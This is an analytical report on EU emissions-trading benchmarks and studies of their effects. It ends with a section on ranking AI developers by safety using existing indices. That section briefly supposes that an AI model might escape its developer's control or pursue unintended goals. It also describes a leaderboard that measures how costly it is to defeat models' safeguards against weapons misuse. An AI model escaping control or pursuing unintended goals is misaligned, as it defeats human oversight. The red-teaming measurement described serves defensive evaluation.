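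For 2026, the Commission took 43% of an adjusted cap of 1,181 million allowances and subtracted 75 million for two EU funds, which left 432 million for free allocation. By 2030 this maximum falls to 319 million. Claims are higher than these amounts over the five years, but the Commission had two reserves to draw on:

| 2026–2030 | Allowances (millions) |
|---|---|
| Yearly maximums, added up | 1,939 |
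| Left over from 2021–2025 | 126 |
| Needed from the buffer | 289 |
| Total claims, before the reduction for CBAM | 2,354 |

The buffer consists of up to 3% (368 million) of all allowances for 2021–2030, which lawmakers set aside in 2018 to avoid another cut. Without it, and with claims spread evenly over the five years, the factor would have been about 95% in 2028, 76% in 2029 and 68% in 2030, and the exemption would have mattered a great deal.

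About 79 million allowances remained in the buffer. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would have used all of them to raise the heat and fuel benchmarks. The November deal calls for about 121 million, so roughly 42 million must come from elsewhere to keep the factor at 100%.

The exemption will probably start to matter in 2031. In *Out of balance*, Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) expect the factor to apply from that year, even though the July 2026 proposal would enlarge the buffer to 4%. They estimate that free allocation for plants outside CBAM will fall from 1,392 million allowances in 2026–2030 to 690 million in 2031–2035 under the proposal, or to 588 million under current law.

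Once the factor applies, changing the benchmarks changes only how plants share the total. Graichen and colleagues also warn that as more zero-carbon plants enter the best tenth, owners will find it harder to predict their allocation and to finance new equipment. They suggest that lowering all benchmarks by 0.3% a year might have been better. That would be more predictable, but the benchmarks would no longer reflect what the best plants achieve.

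### The dirtiest fifth and their plans

The rule for the dirtiest fifth applies to plants above the 80th percentile of a product's benchmark curve, meaning that about 80% of plants emit less per tonne. *Conditionality related to climate neutrality plans*, a table available from Spain's environment ministry, gives the cut-off for all 52 products. Here are six of them, next to the median from the Commission's first revision:

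| Tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne of product, 2016/2017 | Median | Cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey cement clinker | 0.816 | 0.856 | 5% |
| Hot metal | 1.443 | 1.522 | 5% |
| Tissue | 0.352 | 0.441 | 25% |
| Hydrogen | 9.32 | 13.01 | 40% |
| Newsprint | 0.157 | 0.248 | 58% |
| Nitric acid | 0.184 | 0.343 | 86% |

A cement kiln can be in the dirtiest fifth while emitting only 5% more than the median kiln, but a nitric acid plant has to emit almost twice as much as the median plant. The heat and fuel benchmarks have no cut-off, so the rule for the dirtiest fifth does not cover the thousands of sub-installations that use them.

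The test uses each plant's average emissions in 2016 and 2017, although lawmakers adopted the rule in 2023. A plant that was above the cut-off in those years stays above it, even if its owner rebuilt the kiln in 2020 or cuts emissions further. The ranking itself therefore gives owners no reason to cut emissions, so any effect has to come from the plan.

A climate-neutrality plan sets out the measures and investments that will bring a plant to climate neutrality by 2050, with targets for every fifth year. A verifier checks whether the plant has met them, starting with those for the end of 2025. In Germany, operators had to draw up their plans by 5 May 2024 and submit them by 21 June, according to *Climate neutrality plans*, guidance from DEHSt, the national emissions trading authority.

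While officials were working out the details of the rule, energy-intensive industries argued in FuelsEurope's *Joint feedback by energy intensive industries to the Expert Group* that one sub-installation above the cut-off should not expose the whole plant to the penalty. Suppose a chemical site gets 50,000 free allowances for a hydrogen unit above the cut-off and 450,000 for everything else. The site would lose 10,000 allowances if a 20% cut applied only to the hydrogen unit, and 100,000 if it applied to the whole site. A competitor with only an identical hydrogen unit would lose 10,000 either way.

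It is unclear how many plants filed plans and how many lost allowances. For clinker alone, about 38 of the 191 ranked plants were above the cut-off. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2026/1312* (2026) approved the national lists of plants for 2026–2030 and rejected two installations because they burned almost only biomass, but it includes no figures on plans or penalties.

Most owners had a strong reason to file a plan. A lime plant that makes 200,000 tonnes a year is due 138,600 free allowances, so the 20% cut would cost it about €2 million a year, surely far more than writing the plan. Small plants are more likely to have accepted the cut. For a plant that gets 2,000 free allowances, the cut would cost €29,000 a year, and consultants and verifiers could cost about as much.

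A plant can file a plan without cutting its emissions. In *Emissions trading system* (2023), a response to the draft rules, Carbon Market Watch called for strong obligations on operators for as long as they receive free allowances. In November 2026, the Clean Air Task Force judged that the conditions on free allocation had so far given industry only a very limited incentive to decarbonise. That is plausible, but the first targets had fallen due less than a year earlier, so it is too early to know whether verifiers will enforce them.

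### Tying free allowances to investment

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in July, would in 2031 replace the rule for the dirtiest fifth with a condition for nearly all plants. As already described, plants would receive 80% of their free allowances for a plan and 20% for results. The Commission concedes that in many sectors free allocation "has not been conducive to driving transformational change".

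Suppose a plant is due 500,000 free allowances over five years, worth €36.5 million at €73 each. Its owner would have to invest at least that much in cutting emissions within the EU. The plant would receive 80,000 allowances a year and the remaining 100,000, worth €7.3 million, only after verification. The Clean Air Task Force calculates that the final allowances for the first period could arrive as late as 2037.

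The group's main criticism is that an owner who files a plan and then invests nothing keeps the first 80%, unless production moves outside the EU. In this example, that owner keeps allowances worth €29.2 million and loses €7.3 million. Investing €36.5 million to get the last €7.3 million makes sense only if the new equipment earns back at least €29.2 million through lower energy and carbon costs or higher sales. The condition could therefore lead owners to invest in projects that nearly pay for themselves, but it is too weak to bring about expensive ones. Withholding a larger share or reclaiming allowances from owners who don't invest would strengthen it.

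Supporters argue that companies should do something in return for public support. "Free allocation does not mean free cash," Climate Commissioner Wopke Hoekstra said, according to S&P Global (2026). In the Commission's consultation, the energy sector and civil society were the main supporters of an investment condition. In Carbon Brief's *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action*, Kirsten Scholl of the think tank Epico called it a "step in the right direction" but warned against excessive paperwork.

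BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, wants to abolish the existing conditions, López Hernández reports. The best practical objection to them is that some owners cannot cut emissions on schedule, however willing they are to invest, because an electric furnace needs a grid connection and carbon capture needs a pipeline. Large plants also replace their main equipment every few decades rather than every five years. The European Commission would let several plants meet the condition together, so that one could invest on behalf of the others. That helps, but much still depends on how the Commission later defines a "significant" emissions reduction.

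The proposal would exempt the 10% most efficient installations under each benchmark, along with small plants and those with low or zero emissions. The exemption is reasonable for a plant that has already installed the best available equipment. But as the paper mills show, a plant can also be in the best tenth because it burns wood in an old, wasteful boiler. Its owner would not have to invest either.

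### Nearly equal plants on either side of a cut-off

In a hypothetical example, four lime plants each make 200,000 tonnes a year, and the correction factor is again 78.01%. Two are close to the average of the best tenth, 0.771 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of lime. The other two are close to the cut-off for the dirtiest fifth, 1.1403, and neither has a plan.

| Emission intensity | Extra emissions (tonnes of CO2) | Cost of the extra emissions | Cost of being above the line |
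|---|---|---|---|
| 0.772 instead of 0.770 | 400 | €29,000 | €2.2 million |
| 1.141 instead of 1.140 | 200 | €15,000 | €2.0 million |

A small error in measuring fuel or output could reverse the order of either pair. The option to file a plan largely solves this problem for the dirtier pair, because the owner just above the line can use it to avoid the penalty. An owner who just misses the exemption from the correction factor has no such option.

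Large rewards at a cut-off can also distort behaviour. In 2012, production thresholds led cement makers to produce clinker they did not need. The cheapest way to move up a few places in a ranking may be to buy heat or a half-finished material from a neighbour, which moves the emissions to someone else's site. The best-tenth average would be harder to aim for than a production threshold because it depends on competitors' figures, but this uncertainty also makes the exemption a poor basis for an investment decision.

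A sliding scale would avoid the jump. For example, the penalty could rise from zero at the cut-off to 40% for the dirtiest plant. If that plant emitted 1.6 tonnes per tonne of lime, the plant at 1.141 would lose about €6,000 a year instead of €2 million. The carbon price is already gradual, since owners pay for every extra tonne. A sharp cut-off is easier to defend for deciding who has to write a plan than for deciding who receives millions of euros in allowances.

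## What studies of plants found: did benchmark allocation reward cleaner plants?

An allocation rule can reward cleaner plants in at least four ways. It can give them more free allowances relative to their emissions than dirtier plants get, give their owners a stronger incentive to cut the next tonne, make them more likely to stay open, or lead owners to invest more in clean technology. A rule can do the first without doing any of the others, and economists have mostly studied the four effects separately.

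### Why free allowances should not affect abatement

In a carbon market without frictions, the allowance price decides how far each owner cuts emissions. The number of free allowances changes only how much money the owner has afterwards. Suppose a plant would emit E tonnes, receives F free allowances, and can cut its emissions by *a* tonnes at a total cost of C(*a*). If allowances cost *p* each, the owner's total cost is:

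Total cost = C(*a*) + *p* × (E − *a* − F)

The owner keeps cutting emissions until avoiding one more tonne costs as much as an allowance. The number of free allowances doesn't affect this decision, because it stays the same whatever the plant emits. For example, a plant might be able to avoid 40,000 tonnes at €50 a tonne and another 40,000 at €95 a tonne. At an allowance price of €73, the owner makes the first cut but not the second, whether the plant has 450,000 free allowances or 100,000.

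*How neutral is the choice of the allocation mechanism in cap-and-trade schemes?* (De Vivo and Marin, 2018) traces this idea to the economist Ronald Coase. In 1972, David Montgomery showed that it holds in a frictionless permit market if each plant's free amount is fixed in advance. Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins later named it the independence property. It lets lawmakers give allowances to the industries they want to help without changing which plants cut emissions.

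If the property holds, benchmarks give money to clean plants, but the incentive to cut emissions comes entirely from the allowance price, *p*. The old allocation rule violated the condition that free allocation, F, is fixed. If the owner loses *u* later allowances for each tonne cut, cutting a tonne is worth only *p* × (1 − *u*). With *u* at 0.9 and a price of €73, that is €7.30. Benchmarks bring *u* close to zero for most plants. The main exceptions are products with very few plants and the fuel benchmark.

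Real markets have frictions, and these can make the number of free allowances matter:

- Trading takes time and expertise. A small company may prefer to cut emissions until its free allowances are enough, even if buying more would be cheaper.
- In experiments, people often demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. Managers who think this way may hold on to free allowances they should sell.
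- A company that cannot borrow may have to spend its equipment budget on allowances. In this case, fewer free allowances could lead to less abatement.
- A plant that closes loses its free allowances, so they can keep a plant open that would otherwise shut.

The last of these can have a large effect. Suppose a plant earns €5 million a year before carbon costs and emits 100,000 tonnes. With 80,000 free allowances, it pays €1.5 million for the rest and makes a profit. With 20,000, it pays €5.8 million and loses money, so the owner closes it. The allowance price and the cost of cutting emissions are the same in both cases.

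Testing the independence property is difficult because large emitters usually receive more free allowances, so emissions and free allowances go together whether or not one affects the other. In 2018, De Vivo and Marin knew of only two studies that had solved this problem. One examined a Californian market for local air pollutants, and the other used an irregularity in Spain's rule for allocating allowances to fossil fuel power stations. Neither found a significant effect of free allowances on emissions.

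De Vivo and Marin studied the 2013 change, when some industries kept their free allowances and others had to buy a growing share. They concluded that the allocation method affected abatement. However, the EU had sorted these industries by trade and carbon costs, both of which can affect emissions in other ways. The comparison also provides little evidence about clean and dirty plants that share a benchmark.

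### Did cleaner plants get more allowances?

Among plants making the same product, the formula lets cleaner ones cover a larger share of their emissions with free allowances. It does not show how much the switch to benchmarks changed in practice, or whether the plants that gained were cleaner than those that lost.

*Free allocations in EU ETS Phase 3* (Lecourt, Pallière and Sartor, 2013) matched the preliminary allocation plans of 20 countries with earlier data for more than 3,800 industrial plants. Before any correction factor, free allocation was due to fall by an average of 20.6% from Phase 2 to Phase 3. In most industries, this change varied far more between plants in the same country than between countries. Differences within countries accounted for 74% of the variation in cement, 90% in iron and steel, and 91% in glass. This would be expected if benchmarks separated plants by their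 emissions, but it could also reflect how generous the old national rules had been to each plant.

Lecourt and colleagues then tested whether dirtier producers lost more. They had no data on the emission intensity of individual plants, so they compared national industries, such as Polish cement or Swedish paper, with 41 observations across cement, steel and paper. An industry whose fuel emitted one more tonne of CO2 per tonne of oil equivalent had its allocation cut by about 8 percentage points more. Coal emits roughly 1.6 tonnes more than natural gas on this measure, so an industry running entirely on coal would lose about 13 points more than one running on gas. Industries that had received too many allowances in 2008 also lost more.

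Energy use per tonne of product had no significant effect. This fits what happened with paper mills, where a wasteful mill that burned wood could outrank an efficient one that burned gas. The evidence is thin, however, because the model explains only about 30% of the differences and the economists removed three outliers. A result for national industries also may not hold for the plants within them.

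The same study estimated how many plants would have fewer free allowances than emissions, depending on how much industry produced:

| Share of plants short of free allowances | 2008 | Phase 3, with emissions as low as in 2011 | Phase 3, with emissions as in the historical base years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement | 22% | 24% | 83% |
| Glass | 37% | 67% | 81% |
| Pulp and paper | 31% | 56% | 65% |
| Iron and steel | 29% | 28% | 50% |

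In cement, the recession made more difference than the benchmark to whether a plant had enough allowances. With output as low as in 2011, about three quarters of the plants would have allowances to spare, and these must include many that performed below average. The owner of a clean kiln still had more allowances to sell than the owner of a dirty one of the same size, but few owners of dirty kilns had to buy any.

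Later data confirm that the switch to benchmarks moved many allowances between plants. Among the 2,150 installations that Eichhammer and colleagues studied, total free allocation in 2013 was 22% below the yearly average for 2008–2012. Roughly 15% of the plants lost more than half their allowances, while a quarter gained. The changes varied most among paper mills. The median mill lost 22%, but one in ten received more than 2.5 times as much as before, and 18 of the 493 mills received more than ten times.

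Most industries that had received too many allowances in 2008 lost some of the excess, but the Swedish paper industry gained. Eichhammer and colleagues attribute such gains in Scandinavia partly to the mills' use of biomass, which had kept their allocations low when these were based on past emissions.

### Did emissions per tonne of product fall?

If benchmarks gave owners a stronger incentive to cut, emissions per tonne of product should have fallen after 2013, or from about 2009 if owners acted early. Eichhammer and colleagues checked this for four products that together cause about 40% of industrial emissions in the carbon market. Nitric acid improved tenfold, but mostly before 2013 and with help from permits and offset credits. The other three barely improved:

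- In cement clinker, emissions per tonne were stable from 2005 to 2011 and then rose slightly, probably because many kilns were running at part load.
- In iron making, they rose during the 2009 recession and then fell back, though not quite to their earlier level. The researchers saw no sign that companies had installed low-carbon technology on any scale.
- In ammonia, energy use per tonne fell by about 2.3% in nine years, mainly in Eastern Europe, where natural gas had become more expensive.

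The clinker result can be reconciled with the European Commission's figures, which show the best tenth of kilns improving by almost 6% between 2007/2008 and 2016/2017. The leading kilns may have improved while the rest did not, which would mean that the ranking identified good performers without leading others to copy them.

This was a weak test of the benchmarks, because allowances cost less than €10 for most of the period and few projects pay off at that price. The researchers also lacked output data for the plants in their sample after about 2008 and had to estimate it from industry statistics, because the EU's registry records emissions but not output. They recommended adding production data to the registry, at least as an index.

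### French plants that lost more of their allowances

Marchioro's *Carbon Permits, Plant Emissions and Industry Dynamics* comes closest to a direct test of benchmarks. It compares plants within the carbon market, so all of them faced the same allowance price. The sample is 517 French industrial plants that were in the market in 2005 and still active when benchmarks began in 2013. The data run to 2020.

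Marchioro calculated how much each plant's free allocation changed between 2012 and 2013, and compared the change with the median for the same activity, such as making glass or cement. In one example, two cement plants had each received about 323,000 allowances a year. The first lost 15% in 2013 and the second lost 20%. The median loss among cement plants was 18%, so only the second plant was in the deep-cut group. This group had 262 plants, and the comparison group had 255.

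The study then estimates how much more emissions fell in the deep-cut group than in the other group. Comparing the groups' changes in emissions instead of their levels removes the effects of lasting differences between plants and of shocks that hit all of them. Emissions in the two groups followed similar trends until 2011, when the Commission published the benchmark rules, and began to diverge before the rules took effect.

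| Extra fall in the deep-cut group's emissions | All plants | Only plants that stayed active |
|---|---|---|
| Typical plant, leaving out years without emissions | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Total emissions, counting closed plants as zero | 28.5% | 19.4% |

About a third of the extra fall in total emissions came from plants that left the market. Companies with several plants also moved production from those with deep cuts to their other plants. When Marchioro added up each company's plants, the effect shrank by 30–40%. These two shares overlap, because a company can close one plant and expand another, so they can't be added together. But at least a third of the extra reductions came from exits or shifts within companies rather than from cleaner production at the same plant.

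Moving production to a cleaner plant helps the climate. The study cannot show how often this happened because it has no data on each plant's output.

The evidence that surviving plants became cleaner is weaker than the table suggests. Ninety plants in the sample received more allowances in 2013 than in 2012. Without them, the extra fall at a typical surviving plant is only 7.1% and no longer statistically significant.

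Plants with deep cuts in their allocation also tended to be dirtier to begin with, and a dirty plant often has more cheap ways to reduce emissions. Its owner might have reduced emissions more at the same carbon price even if the allocation had not changed. Marchioro acknowledges that the study cannot formally test the independence property, because the size of each allocation cut depended on the plant's own past emissions and output.

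The financial losses were also modest. Plants in the deep-cut group lost 45% of their allowances on average. A plant that had been getting 154,000 a year would lose about 69,000, worth less than €0.7 million a year while the price was below €10. That loss could matter to a struggling factory, but it seems small to have caused a 28% effect on emissions. Owners may have expected higher prices later, or the plants with deep cuts may have been in decline for other reasons.

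Plants that had saved many allowances from earlier years reacted to the cuts about as much as other plants did, so a shortage of allowances does not seem to explain the reaction.

Alder, Franzmeyer and Hattemer (2025), whose work Marchioro summarises, also found that companies reduced emissions after losing free allowances. They explain this with a model in which losing allowances raises the fixed costs of a company that makes several products, so it drops its least productive lines. This would be another case of emissions falling because production stopped. Their data cover only companies that survived the whole period, so they could not study closures.

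### Which plants closed

Of the 517 French plants, 77 had left the carbon market by 2020. Marchioro used press reports, company websites and official inspection records to find out why:

| Reason for leaving | Plants |
|---|---|
| Confirmed shutdown | 30 |
| Still open, but with combustion capacity below 20 megawatts | 23 |
| Merger with another plant | 10 |
| Unknown | 14 |

A combustion plant has to join the market once its capacity reaches 20 megawatts. Many of the 23 plants had capacities just below that threshold, which suggests that some owners reduced capacity to escape the rules. These plants left the data without necessarily becoming cleaner.

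In any given year, a plant in the deep-cut group was about 1.7 times as likely to leave the market as one in the comparison group. It was about 2.2 times as likely to shut down, if the 14 unexplained cases count as shutdowns. Marchioro also reports that deep cuts more than doubled the risk of leaving for plants whose owner had no other plant, and suggests that these owners could not shift production elsewhere. This result is less certain, because the difference between single-plant and multi-plant owners is not statistically significant and reverses when only shutdowns are counted.

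Plants could have suffered a deep cut for two reasons. They may have been far dirtier than the benchmark, or they may simply have received too many allowances before. Marchioro separated these with a short calculation:

2013 allocation ÷ 2012 allocation = reduction factors ÷ (*g* × *θ*)

Here *g* is the plant's past emission intensity divided by its benchmark, and *θ* is its old allocation divided by its past emissions. The reduction factors are the correction factor, 0.9427 in 2013, and the carbon-leakage factor, which was 1 for exposed sectors. A plant in an exposed sector that emitted 25% more than its benchmark and had been getting 10% more allowances than it needed would receive 0.9427 ÷ (1.25 × 1.10), or 69%, of its old allocation. A plant with the same earlier surplus that exactly met its benchmark would receive 86%.

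A plant's distance from the benchmark explained whether it left the market, but earlier over-allocation did not. If one plant's *g* was twice as high as another's, its risk of leaving was about a third higher. The link was weaker for shutdowns alone, but the risk of shutdown was especially high for plants that were both dirty and used to generous allocations. Of the four meanings of reward, this study offers the most direct evidence on survival, since cleaner plants were more likely to remain in the market.

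The result rests on at most 26 of the 77 exits, including 11 in the pulp category, five in ceramics and three in cement. The other 51 were in the fuel-combustion category, which makes up half the sample and for which the calculation does not work.

Marchioro also had to infer each plant's distance from its benchmark by comparing its new allocation with its past emissions. A factory that generated its own electricity would look dirtier than it was, because its emissions included those from generating the electricity, but its free allowances usually didn't cover them. Old, inefficient plants also often close even without a carbon market. Marchioro treats the findings on exits as suggestive. Dirtier plants were more likely to disappear under the new rules, but the study doesn't show how many would have disappeared anyway.

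### Cleaner newcomers in Italy

The French study leaves out plants that joined the market later. *Emissions Abatement* (Guerriero and Pacelli, 2023) includes them and uses each plant's output in tonnes, which most researchers lack. It covers 658 Italian plants from 2005 to 2019, and compares paper, glass, food and textiles, which lost a large share of their free allowances in 2013, with steel, refining and ceramics, which did not.

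After 2013, emissions per tonne of product rose by about 0.065 tonnes in the industries that kept their allowances and by about 0.010 tonnes in those that lost them, according to the regression. Emissions per tonne in the industries that lost allowances were 0.054 tonnes lower than they would have been if they had followed the other group.

This difference came mainly from plants that joined the market in 2013. These newcomers were cleaner than the established plants in industries with fewer free allowances, but dirtier in industries that kept their allowances. Plants that had been in the market since 2005 contributed little, and the economists saw no clear change in the fuels those plants used. These results match a theory that free allowances do not change an existing plant's incentive to cut emissions but make it easier for dirty producers to enter.

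A simpler possible explanation is that some "new entrants" were old factories that had only just come under the rules, because the EU extended the market to more kinds of plants in 2013. About 38% of the newcomers were food producers. If food factories emit less per tonne than paper mills, adding many of them lowers the group's average even if nobody has built a cleaner plant. The study also compares industries with each other, not plants with their benchmarks, so it supports reducing free allocation more than it supports a particular way of distributing it.

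### The effect of the whole carbon market

Studies of the market as a whole find much larger effects, especially in recent years. In *The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions*, Bogachev and Venmans (2026) compared plants in the market with plants outside it that had similar emissions. They used data from France, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK, where even fairly small plants have to report their CO2. They estimate that the market reduced emissions by 12% in 2008–2012, 18% in 2013–2020 and 41% in 2021–2023. The last estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 21% to 57%. Most of the plants in the study were small.

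The study cannot show that benchmarks caused the increase after 2013, because its comparison captures the combined effect of being in the market, including the carbon price and free allowances. The 12% reduction came before benchmarks existed. The largest reduction came when allowances were far more expensive than before, which would encourage abatement under any method of allocation. The sample also includes power stations, which have received almost no free allowances since 2013. To isolate the effect of benchmarks, researchers would need to compare similar plants that faced the same carbon price under different allocation rules.

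The timing of emission reductions in a Belgian study supports the view that the allowance price caused most of them. In *Emission trading and overlapping environmental support*, Mulier, Ovaere and Stimpfle (2024) studied emissions after lawmakers tightened the market in 2017 and the price rose from about €5 to between €60 and €100. From 2017 to 2023, the least efficient plants reduced their emissions by almost 25% more than efficient plants in the same industry. In manufacturing, the difference was almost 7%. The benchmark values did not change between 2013 and 2020, so they cannot explain why the reductions began to grow after 2017, although the first revision may have contributed from 2021.

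Other research that Bogachev and Venmans review seems to suggest instead that allocation affects emissions. After the same price rise, companies that received few free allowances relative to their emissions cut emissions by 7% more than companies that received many. The economists take this as a sign that free allowances influence companies in practice, whatever the theory predicts. But under a benchmark, the companies with few allowances relative to their emissions are mostly the dirtier ones. They may have cut more because they were short of allowances, or because they had more emissions that were cheap to avoid. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to compare equally dirty plants with different allocations.

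Other public support may have weakened the response to the carbon price. Mulier and colleagues found that in countries that compensate energy-intensive companies generously for their costs, inefficient manufacturing plants cut their emissions by at least 7% less than similar plants elsewhere. This compensation differs from free allowances, so the finding isn't direct evidence about benchmarks either.

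### The missing official evaluation

The European Commission is best placed to make the missing comparison because it has verified output and emissions data for almost every plant under every benchmark. Outside researchers have to reconstruct either the output or the emissions. Yet the European Court of Auditors found in 2020 that the Commission had not measured the effect of the benchmarks.

The Commission admitted in July 2026 that free allocation had not transformed many sectors. That admission concerns free allocation in general, and does not show how much cleaner or dirtier industry would be if the same allowances had been distributed under another rule.

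For each product, the Commission could use the ranking data for 2016/2017 and 2021/2022 to publish how far the plants in the lower half of the ranking had moved, how many had closed, and how many had improved because they changed fuel or bought in heat. This would show whether the rest of an industry was catching up with its leaders, though it would not prove that benchmarks caused the changes.

### A verdict on each meaning

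Cleaner plants got more free allowances relative to their emissions. The formula ensures this among plants making the same product, and the switch to benchmarks in 2013 moved many allowances between plants. "Cleaner" means having lower emissions as counted under the rules, which at paper mills often meant burning wood.

Owners probably had more incentive to cut the next tonne of emissions than under the old system, because they no longer had to fear losing most of the benefit in the next allocation. This conclusion rests mainly on theory. The studies have not shown that benchmarks led surviving plants to cut emissions more than the carbon price alone would have.

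The French evidence suggests that cleaner plants were more likely to stay open, which fits the theory that free allowances can affect whether a plant closes. But it comes from one country and very few closures, and some of the dirtier plants would probably have closed under any allocation rule.

The case that benchmarks increased investment in clean technology is the weakest. Nitric acid producers invested, but they also had permits and offset credits to consider. Clinker and iron producers showed little sign of increased investment by 2017, and established plants in Italy hardly changed. A study that Bogachev and Venmans cite found that the carbon market as a whole encouraged low-carbon research, including 100 to 150 additional patents in the UK. Those patents date from 2005–2012, before any plant received allowances under a benchmark.

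## What the record implies for ranking AI developers by safety

A government could rank the companies that build the most capable AI models the way the EU ranks factories. Companies with better demonstrated safety would be allowed a larger share of something the government wants to limit, such as catastrophic risk, computing power for training, or the number of customers a model may serve.

This hypothetical rule would go further than the EU's benchmarks, which give clean and dirty plants the same number of free allowances per tonne of product. The emissions cap also limits the damage from a bad benchmark. Nitric acid producers received allowances they didn't need, but the total supply of allowances stayed the same. A government that overrated an AI developer's safety would let that developer take more risk.

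### Who ranks AI developers now

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged their grades.

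The ratings from SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, are narrower. They cover the safety frameworks in which companies set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so individual scores may have changed.

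Five companies appear in both rankings:

| | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety framework only | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |

The institute also gave a D- to the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and an F to China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral.

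The two rankings agree on the top two companies but not on the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted only written commitments, while other rankings also include safety research and published test results. Meta had committed more explicitly to modelling risks, whereas Google DeepMind relied more on words like "may". But the institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind ahead even when they compared only frameworks, using indicators taken from SaferAI. Both companies revised their frameworks between the two assessments, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from judgement.

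The top ranking also depends on how the parts of the score are weighted. SaferAI gives equal weight to four parts of each framework. If it gave 30% each to identifying and analysing risks and 20% each to treating and governing them, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 32.6% to 32.1%. Similarly, two electric steel furnaces could swap ranks when the Commission changed its figure for emissions from electricity.

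G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third in the SaferAI ranking with 24%. SaferAI's researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The score may be deserved, but a government that handed out valuable permits based on such a ranking would need raters without such ties. The EU had a similar problem when industry associations wrote the rule books for their own members' data.

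Other rankings compare models instead of companies. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A company could do well on this measure and still have poor security or no plan for more dangerous models.

### The best tenth of nine companies

The top ten percent of nine companies rounds to one company. A wider definition of the industry would hardly help, because the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for advanced AI assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers.

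The leading developer would therefore set its own next standard, as the cleanest adipic acid plant did. Each safeguard it added would raise the standard it later had to meet, so it could keep the standard low by adding none. A change at a single company could also raise or lower the requirements for everyone else.

Ranks can change quickly too. Between the institute's winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. EU benchmark values last five years so that owners can plan investments around them. A developer whose computing power depended on its rank might lose much of that power halfway through building a data centre.

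SaferAI's "peer ceiling" is a benchmark that can be used despite the small number of companies. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company's framework achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all the practices behind those scores would score 51%, compared with a median of 18%. Even Anthropic, with 34%, would have a lot to improve.

The ceiling can still fall if a company drops a practice that few others have. G42 scored 90% for its management committee on AI risk, and no other company scored above 25%. If G42 abolished the committee, the ceiling on that criterion would drop to 25%. A regulator could prevent this by never lowering a standard once set, much as the EU's minimum cuts kept the hot metal benchmark from rising.

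Some of the best practices may also be written down but mostly not carried out. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that led in capabilities. These companies may have found improvements that the leaders missed, or they may find ambitious promises easier to write because they face less pressure to keep them.

The best developer in a group can still be unsafe. Suppose a government divided 100 units of computing power in proportion to the institute's numerical scores. Anthropic would get about 23 units, although the reviewers gave it a D+ for existential safety, which covers its preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The three companies with failing grades would together get almost 13. A ranking can help divide a total, but someone still has to decide how large the total should be and whether every company should get a share.

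### There is no tonne of risk

A tonne of CO2 equivalent has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so EU officials can add up the emissions of thousands of plants and compare the total with the cap.

Catastrophic risk from AI has no such unit. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or it might escape its developer's control, and there is no agreed way to convert one of these risks into another. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies published the probability and severity of the scenarios it was worried about, and all 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

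The EU's rules for AI do not supply a unit either. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. It requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but lets them express the result as "moderate" or "critical". Each developer defines its own risk levels, which must be measurable but need not match another company's, and nobody can add them up and check the total against a cap.

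Even if everyone agreed on how to measure risk, it would be unclear what to divide it by. Take two invented developers:

| | Developer P | Developer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of causing a catastrophe in a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Users | 100 million | 10 million |
| Chance per million users | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

Developer P looks twice as safe per user but is five times as likely to cause a catastrophe. Dividing by output makes sense for clinker because emissions grow with production, and a tonne from a clean kiln can replace a tonne from a dirty one. But if thieves steal a dangerous model, the harm they can do doesn't depend on how many users the model had.

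Computing power is easier to count. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A government could cap total computing power and use a safety ranking to divide it among developers. But computing power is an input, like the gas that a tile maker burns, and it is only loosely related to risk. The experts behind the EU's code warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, most of them much less advanced than the leading ones.

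A larger share of computing power could also let the safest developer train a more capable model, and the safeguards that earned it the top rank might not be enough for that model. The emissions system does not have this problem, because extra allowances do not make a cement maker's kiln more dangerous.

A narrower question about safety can have a usable unit of measurement. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, compares how well four leading models resist people who want help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on each model and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat its safeguards reliably. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models, and the two strongest withstood every attack.

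This ranking comes closest to a benchmark curve, because an outsider measured every model by the same method and in the same unit. But the dollar figures depend on FAR.AI's own tools, and a skilled attacker might find cheaper methods. The figures also cover only deliberate misuse, and a model that is very hard to misuse can still pursue goals its developer did not intend.

### What outsiders can check

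The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies mostly on public information and, unlike the verifiers who check EU plants' emissions, cannot confirm what the companies report. It also sent the companies a survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer it. A low grade may therefore reflect poor safety, poor disclosure or both.

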